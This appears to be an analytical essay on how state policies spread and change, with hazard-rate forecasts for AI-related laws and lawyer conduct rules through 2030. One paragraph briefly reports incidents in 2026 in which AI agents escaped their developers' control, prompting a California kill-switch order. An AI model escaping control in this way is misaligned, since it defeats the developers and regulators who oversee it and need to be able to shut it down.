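Researchers call the rewriting of a policy as it spreads "reinvention". In *Innovation and Reinvention in State Policymaking*, Glick and Hays (1991) argued that studies of adoption dates wrongly treat every adopter as having the same policy. They examined living will laws, which let people refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance. The laws varied considerably between states, and both early and late adopters kept changing theirs.

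California passed the first living will law in 1976, starting the spread of such laws to other states. Under California's law, a living will bound doctors only if the patient had signed or re-signed it at least 14 days after learning that they had a terminal condition, and the document expired after five years. In 1985 a national commission that drafts uniform state laws published a model act without either restriction, and it revised the model in 1989. California replaced its own law with a version of the revised model in 1991.

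How much of a first text survives also depends on which version later states copy. Suppose each adopter keeps 90% of the core terms in the text it copies and never restores a term that an earlier state dropped. If every state copies the most recent law, then:

share of the first text left after n copies = 0.9^n

If each state copies the previous state's text and keeps 90% of its terms, 59% of the original terms remain after five copies and 35% after ten. If every state instead copies the first text, each keeps 90% of the original terms, however many states there are. Most states adopted the lawyers' duty of technology competence by copying the ABA's wording directly, which helps explain why it changed so little in 14 years. Illinois's use of New York's deadline looks more like copying from one state to the next.

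Reinvention can make a policy stronger or weaker. Later adopters may fix problems that the first one discovered, as the model act did for living wills. Those that want the policy less than the first state did may remove its most demanding parts, as Texas did with the duty of reasonable care. A later adopter may also want more than the first, or may find that earlier laws have made a demanding provision easier to pass, as Illinois shows.

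### When first texts last

A jurisdiction's first law seems more likely to last if its supporters settle the main dispute before enacting it. Newsom vetoed California's first major frontier AI bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Legislators drew on the group's report in writing the 2025 law, and the state had already debated how much to require of developers by the time he signed it. Colorado spent two years debating the same question after its governor signed the state's law.

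It also matters whether other states have a rival text to copy. Washington's bill soon became an alternative to California's privacy law, and the model act later became an alternative to California's living will law. New York's bill could have been an alternative to California's frontier law, but New York dropped most of the differences between the two.

Support from the companies bound by a law probably helps too. It helped Virginia's privacy text spread, and OpenAI's endorsement may have done the same for the frontier laws. But companies are more likely to support rules that cost them little, so a baseline that lasts for this reason may also be weak. The data-breach laws, however, lasted despite their cost.

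These explanations rest on only a few laws, several of them from California, so it is easy to find a pattern after the fact. California may soon provide another test. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch" for shutting models down (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

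Newsom leaves office in January 2027. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported in December that Newsom planned another order to let agencies put new AI rules into effect faster. California's 2025 law will remain the baseline if the state adds mandatory standards to it. But if the state replaces the companies' own frameworks with state-written standards, New York and Illinois will be left with a model that California has abandoned.

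## A worked forecast for AI conduct rules

From 2013 to 2019, 38 states adopted the duty of technology competence. Adding up the states still without it at the start of each year gives 219 chances to adopt, so the average adoption hazard was 38 ÷ 219, or 17.4% a year. The simplest forecast assumes that this rate, h, never changes:

states with the rule after t years = 50 × (1 − (1 − h)^t)

The formula gives 27 states after four years, matching the number that had adopted the duty by the end of 2016. The rate comes partly from those same four years, so the match is weaker evidence for the formula than it would otherwise be. The formula also gives nine states after the first year, when only four had adopted the duty.

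A fairer test calculates the rate only from adoptions before the date of the forecast.

| Forecast made at the end of | Average hazard up to then | States forecast four years later | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11% | 26 | 35 |
| 2016 | 16% | 39 | 38 |
| 2021 | 16% | 45 | 40 |

The 2014 forecast is too low because adoptions were about to peak. The 2021 forecast is too high. It has about five of the last ten states adopting the duty by the end of 2025, but none did.

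### Adding a ceiling

A forecast that allows for a halt needs a ceiling, L:

states with the rule after t years = L × (1 − (1 − h)^t)

The hazard now applies only to the states still to adopt before the total reaches the ceiling, L. If L is 40, there were 153 chances to adopt from 2013 to 2021, the hazard is 26% a year, and no states are left to adopt after 2021.

That solves the problem only in hindsight. At the end of 2016, when 27 states had the duty, a forecaster who knew that adoptions would pause at 40 would have predicted 35 states for the end of 2020, and one who assumed no ceiling would have predicted 39. The actual number was 38. Early adoptions are little help in predicting where a rule will stop spreading. Ceilings can also move, as this one did when Rhode Island became the 41st state in June 2026.

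The ceiling therefore has to come from the history of other rules, but most published histories cover rules that spread widely. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) call this pro-innovation bias. They cite a review of studies covering 23 state policies, each adopted by just over 29 states on average. To see what such studies miss, they examined all 43 national interstate compacts, which are agreements that any state can join by adopting a ready-made text.

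| States that joined | Compacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 20 | 47% |
| 11 to 19 | 4 | 9% |
| 20 to 40 | 11 | 26% |
| 41 or more | 8 | 19% |

Compacts are an imperfect guide to AI rules because a state gains little from a compact until others join. They are still a better starting point than the lawyers' duty alone. The duty, adopted by 41 states, would rank in the top fifth of this table, and it is a convenient comparison partly because it spread so far. A forecast based instead on compulsory technology training for lawyers would start from a rule that reached about five states in ten years.

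The bias also distorts estimates of what makes rules spread. Karch and colleagues ran the same event history analysis on all 43 compacts and on only the 19 that at least 20 states had joined. In the smaller, more successful group, neighbouring states appeared to have more than twice as much influence, and complexity more than four times as much. The involvement of professional associations had a clear positive effect across all 43 compacts but no visible effect among the 19. This is a reason for forecasts about AI rules to give more weight to who wrote the template and less to borders and complexity.

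### Counting errors and linked decisions

Counts of AI laws differ even for a finished year. For 2025, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144, a Stanford report cited in Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts 150, and New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts 159. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* (UC Davis) counts only 175 from 2020 to 2025, because the researchers first removed bills they judged not to affect AI.

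The tracker described in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* covers bills that apply across the private sector, and deliberately leaves out many that apply to one industry. A forecast that names a specific duty can be checked against the text of each law, while a forecast of "AI laws" in general would be almost impossible to score.

The number of bills is also a poor guide. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) reports that 3.8% of the state AI bills tracked that year were about chatbots and 11.7% were about automated or high-risk decisions. Chatbots then became the most active subject of 2026, while Colorado dropped the main duty in its law on high-risk decisions.

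Forecasts can also be too confident because states with similar politics tend to move together. Suppose that 15 such states each have a 20% chance of passing a law. The expected number is three. If each decides independently, the standard deviation is:

√(15 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 1.5

If the states' decisions have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 14 × 0.2, or 3.8, and the standard deviation rises to 3.0. The expected number is still three, but totals of zero or seven become much more likely. Decisions can be correlated because one scandal, or one party's change of mind, can influence a whole group of states.

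### How earlier forecasts have done

Few researchers have published forecasts of how state laws will spread. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, collected 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which later became national through Congress, the courts or the president. They described each policy with 40 yes-or-no features, such as its subject and whether its early adopters were rich or populous. A model using all 40 features correctly predicted whether a policy became national 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting "no".

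In the study's data, early adopters' reputations were almost no help in predicting whether a law would go national. This matters for frontier AI laws because their sponsors include California, New York and Illinois, three of the five states the study lists as well-known innovators (the others are Texas and Massachusetts).

Connor and Clauset had more success with timing. They fitted an S-curve to the dates of the first few adoptions and drew the number of states needed for national action at random from past cases. From only the first five states to allow same-sex marriage, they estimated a 39% chance of national action within two years of 2015, the year the Supreme Court acted. But they tested the method on two policies that had already become national. Their curve also always climbs towards 50 states, so it cannot predict that a policy will stall.

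They also forecast when two policies would become national. The median date for legalization of recreational marijuana was 2023. For "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force in self-defence without first trying to retreat, it was 2023 or 2025, depending on how many states' dates they used. Neither had become national policy by the end of 2025. The method had given more than a one-in-four chance that marijuana legalization would come after 2028, so this is not a clear failure, but a missing ceiling would produce this kind of error.

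Forecasts about AI laws have been less precise. At the end of 2025, *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues) predicted that many states would keep legislating on AI despite federal opposition, especially on issues that overlapped with children's safety, and that the divide between Republican and Democratic states would deepen. The first prediction held up. Whether the second did depends on what "divide" means. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reported that the two parties' priorities had moved closer together, but the share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties hardly changed (32% in 2025 and 31% in early 2026).

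State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* follows up a bolder forecast, made in an annual report on the industry, that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump signed an order within two months, but it bans no state laws. For the second half to come true, the Supreme Court had to rule within about a year, and lawsuits seldom reach it that quickly. Combining the two events in one forecast made it much less likely to come true and harder to grade.

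### Adjusting for the four kinds of rule

The four factors below affect the speed and ceiling of adoption. The assumed ceilings are judgements informed by the compacts and by the rules compared earlier.

| Rule | Cost | Author | Competition | Federal pressure | Assumed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA comment on AI | Low, for lawyers | National body | Negligible | Little | 35–45 states |
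| Ethics opinions on AI | Low, for lawyers | Each state's bar | Negligible | Little | 46–50 |
| Frontier-developer laws | High, for a few large companies | California's legislature | Some, though the laws follow users | Strong | 10–25 |
| Laws on automated decisions | Moderate to high, for many employers, landlords and lenders | Rival texts from several states | Some | Strong against discrimination duties, weaker against notices | 15–25 |

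#### An ABA comment on AI

The first uncertainty is whether the ABA will write an AI conduct rule. Law360's *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment* reports that the ABA's House of Delegates clarified the rules on client confidentiality and on prosecutors in August 2026, and does not mention AI. Agenda papers from a committee of the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) reproduce several comments proposed for that meeting, which would put the ABA's own ethics opinions into the Model Rules. The opinions dated from 2011, 2016, 2018 and 2021, so the lags between opinion and meeting were 15, ten, eight and five years.

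With even the shortest of those lags, a comment based on the ABA's 2024 AI opinion would arrive in 2029. The four cases are also a biased sample, since they leave out every opinion that never became a comment. However, AI is more urgent than most of these subjects, and a New York City Bar committee has already asked for a national framework. A reasonable estimate is a 15% chance of an ABA vote by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030.

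If the ABA voted in August 2027, that would be exactly 15 years after its vote on technology competence. Four states had adopted that duty by the end of 2013 and 21 by the end of 2015, so the same pace would produce four adoptions by the end of 2028 and 21 by the end of 2030. State committees would probably respond promptly. Colorado's committee set up a group to study the ABA's new rule on clients with decision-making limitations within about two months of its adoption. But a comment on AI would give courts more to argue about than the 2012 phrase did, and many courts may think that phrase is enough.

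States can also act without the ABA. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* describes a new paragraph in the Scope section of the state's rules, which warns that using AI does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities. Colorado's committee later put other states' AI amendments on its agenda, so at least one state committee is following other states' rule changes.

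#### Ethics opinions

The starting count of states is the least well-supported number in this forecast. It comes from Esquire Solutions' *California Ethics Panel Turns Up the Heat on Artificial Intelligence*, a court-reporting company's blog post, which says "dozens" of states are working on the subject. If that means 24 to 36 states have published guidance, about three years after California did, then the annual hazard (the share of remaining states that publish each year) has been between 20% and 35%. If those rates continue, with a ceiling of 50 states, 33 to 44 states will have published guidance by the end of 2028 and 39 to 47 by the end of 2030.

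A high ceiling is plausible because even states without the duty of technology competence are issuing opinions. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* points out that the comments to the Model Rules treat knowledge of technology as part of competence, although Alabama has never adopted that comment.

#### Frontier-developer laws

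Two of the 50 states passed these laws in 2025, and one of the remaining 48 did in 2026. The hazard, or yearly chance that a state without such a law passes one, is therefore 3 ÷ 98, or about 3%. With no ceiling on the number of states that will ever adopt, that rate gives six states by the end of 2028 and eight or nine by the end of 2030. With a ceiling of 15, the hazard among the willing states is 11%, and the forecasts for the same dates are five and seven. The choice of ceiling therefore hardly affects a four-year forecast, which depends far more on the rate, estimated from only three adoptions.

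Cost seems to have shaped these laws already. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. In 2026, Connecticut adopted only one part of the California model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Brennen lists Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states still considering frontier or chatbot proposals.

Federal pressure could raise or lower the count. According to Brennen and colleagues, the push for a federal moratorium helped start efforts in several Democratic states, including New York. If Congress barred new state duties, the count would stop rising almost at once. The forecast includes a 15% chance of such a law by the end of 2028, since it would need votes from Democrats who now favour letting states go further. A serious incident could speed up adoption, as the ChoicePoint scandal did for data-breach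 laws.

#### Laws on automated decisions

This category has two versions with very different prospects. The first is a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as in Colorado's 2024 law. Brennen and colleagues report that dozens of broad bills of this kind were introduced in 2025 and all of them failed. They failed before Trump's order of December 2025, so the order can't be the main cause, though the administration's wider opposition to diversity programmes may have contributed.

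The second version requires companies to tell people about automated decisions in several fields, such as jobs and housing. Colorado's replacement law and California's regulations both do this from January 2027. Consumer privacy laws suggest how fast rules for ordinary businesses can spread. Two states had them in March 2021, five at the end of 2022 and 19 at the end of 2024, but no state added one in 2025. Notice laws will probably spread more slowly. California and Colorado differ on which systems to cover, so there is no accepted template, and many legislatures now prefer to regulate one subject at a time.

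### The forecasts for 2028 and 2030

These ranges are this reference's own estimates. Each is meant to have about a four-in-five chance of containing the true number of states.

| Rule | December 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA comment on AI, if the ABA approves one in August 2027 | None | 2–10 | 12–30 |
| States' own conduct rules or comments naming AI, if the ABA approves no text | At least 1 | 2–6 | 3–12 |
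| Ethics opinions or similar bar guidance on AI | About 24–36 | 33–44 | 39–48 |
| Frontier-developer laws | 3 | 4–9 | 5–15 |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | None | 0–1 | 0–4 |
| Notice of automated decisions in several fields | 2 | 3–7 | 4–15 |

About one count in five should fall outside its range, and if none do, the ranges were too wide. Several forecasts could also fail together, because a single federal law or scandal would affect more than one row. If the ABA votes later than August 2027, the forecast in the first row shifts later by the same amount of time.

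The scoring rules need to be as definite as the ranges:

- Each state counts once, from the date when the body with the final say approved the text. The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico do not count.
- A repealed law does not count. One that federal law has displaced still does, because the state chose to adopt it.
- A frontier law must require large developers both to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents, so Connecticut's whistleblower provision does not qualify.
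- A notice law must cover at least two fields and be written for automated decisions. A general privacy law does not qualify.
- Nobody should settle the score until a year after each date. Montana's adoption of the competence duty took more than two years to reach the standard list, so even that may be too soon.

Some forecast misses would be more informative than others. If the ABA approved a comment in August 2027 and fewer than 12 states had adopted it by the end of 2030, it would mean that a national template matters less for AI than it did for technology competence. Ten or more frontier laws by the end of 2028 would suggest that this forecast assumes too low a political limit on such laws, particularly if Republican governors had signed some of them.

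### Whether AI changes too fast for these curves

The duty of technology competence took nine years to reach 40 states. AI systems change so much in that time that a rule may end up describing products nobody uses. Bars in California and, as Robert reports, Florida are already replacing or adding to AI advice that is less than three years old.

How much this matters depends on how the rule is written. The ABA's 2012 phrase names no technology, which is why it could cover chatbots a decade later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that compulsory transparency suits frontier AI because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that makes a company publish its own safety practices can stay the same while the practices change, though a computing threshold in the same law is more likely to become outdated.

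The objection is strongest against the forecast's categories. By 2030, legislatures may have moved on to AI agents or some other subject, and the number of frontier-developer laws could fall within the forecast range even if most legislative activity concerned other subjects. That is a reason to stop the forecast at 2030 rather than project a full ten-year curve.

### Whether legislatures now copy faster

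The opposite objection is that a curve based on courts predicts too slow a spread. The best evidence for this objection comes from laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. California and New York passed such laws in 2025. By July 1, 2026, according to Brennen, 14 more states had passed companion chatbot laws or similar ones, most of which build on the first two. Fourteen of the 48 remaining states is a hazard of 29% in half a year, higher than the hazard for the competence duty in any full year. Eight of the 14 states were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control.

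By the same date, though, states had passed fewer AI laws overall, 109 compared with 121 a year earlier, and the number of states passing any had fallen from 39 to 29. Some of that fall is because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Federal pressure may explain some of the rest, but Brennen found no simple pattern by party or by the amount of federal broadband money at stake.

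Chatbot laws had two advantages that the rules in the forecast lack. The chatbot laws protect children, a subject that Trump's order left to the states, and the first texts were ready to copy. Legislatures also copied quickly before 2026 when a subject was popular enough, as with data-breach laws in 2005, so the speed seems to depend more on the subject than on the decade.

Still, the chatbot laws suggest that the upper ends of the ranges may be too low. If frontier laws spread in the first half of 2027 as chatbot laws did a year earlier, about 14 states would pass one, and the total would reach 17 by July. That would exceed the forecast ranges for both 2028 and 2030.
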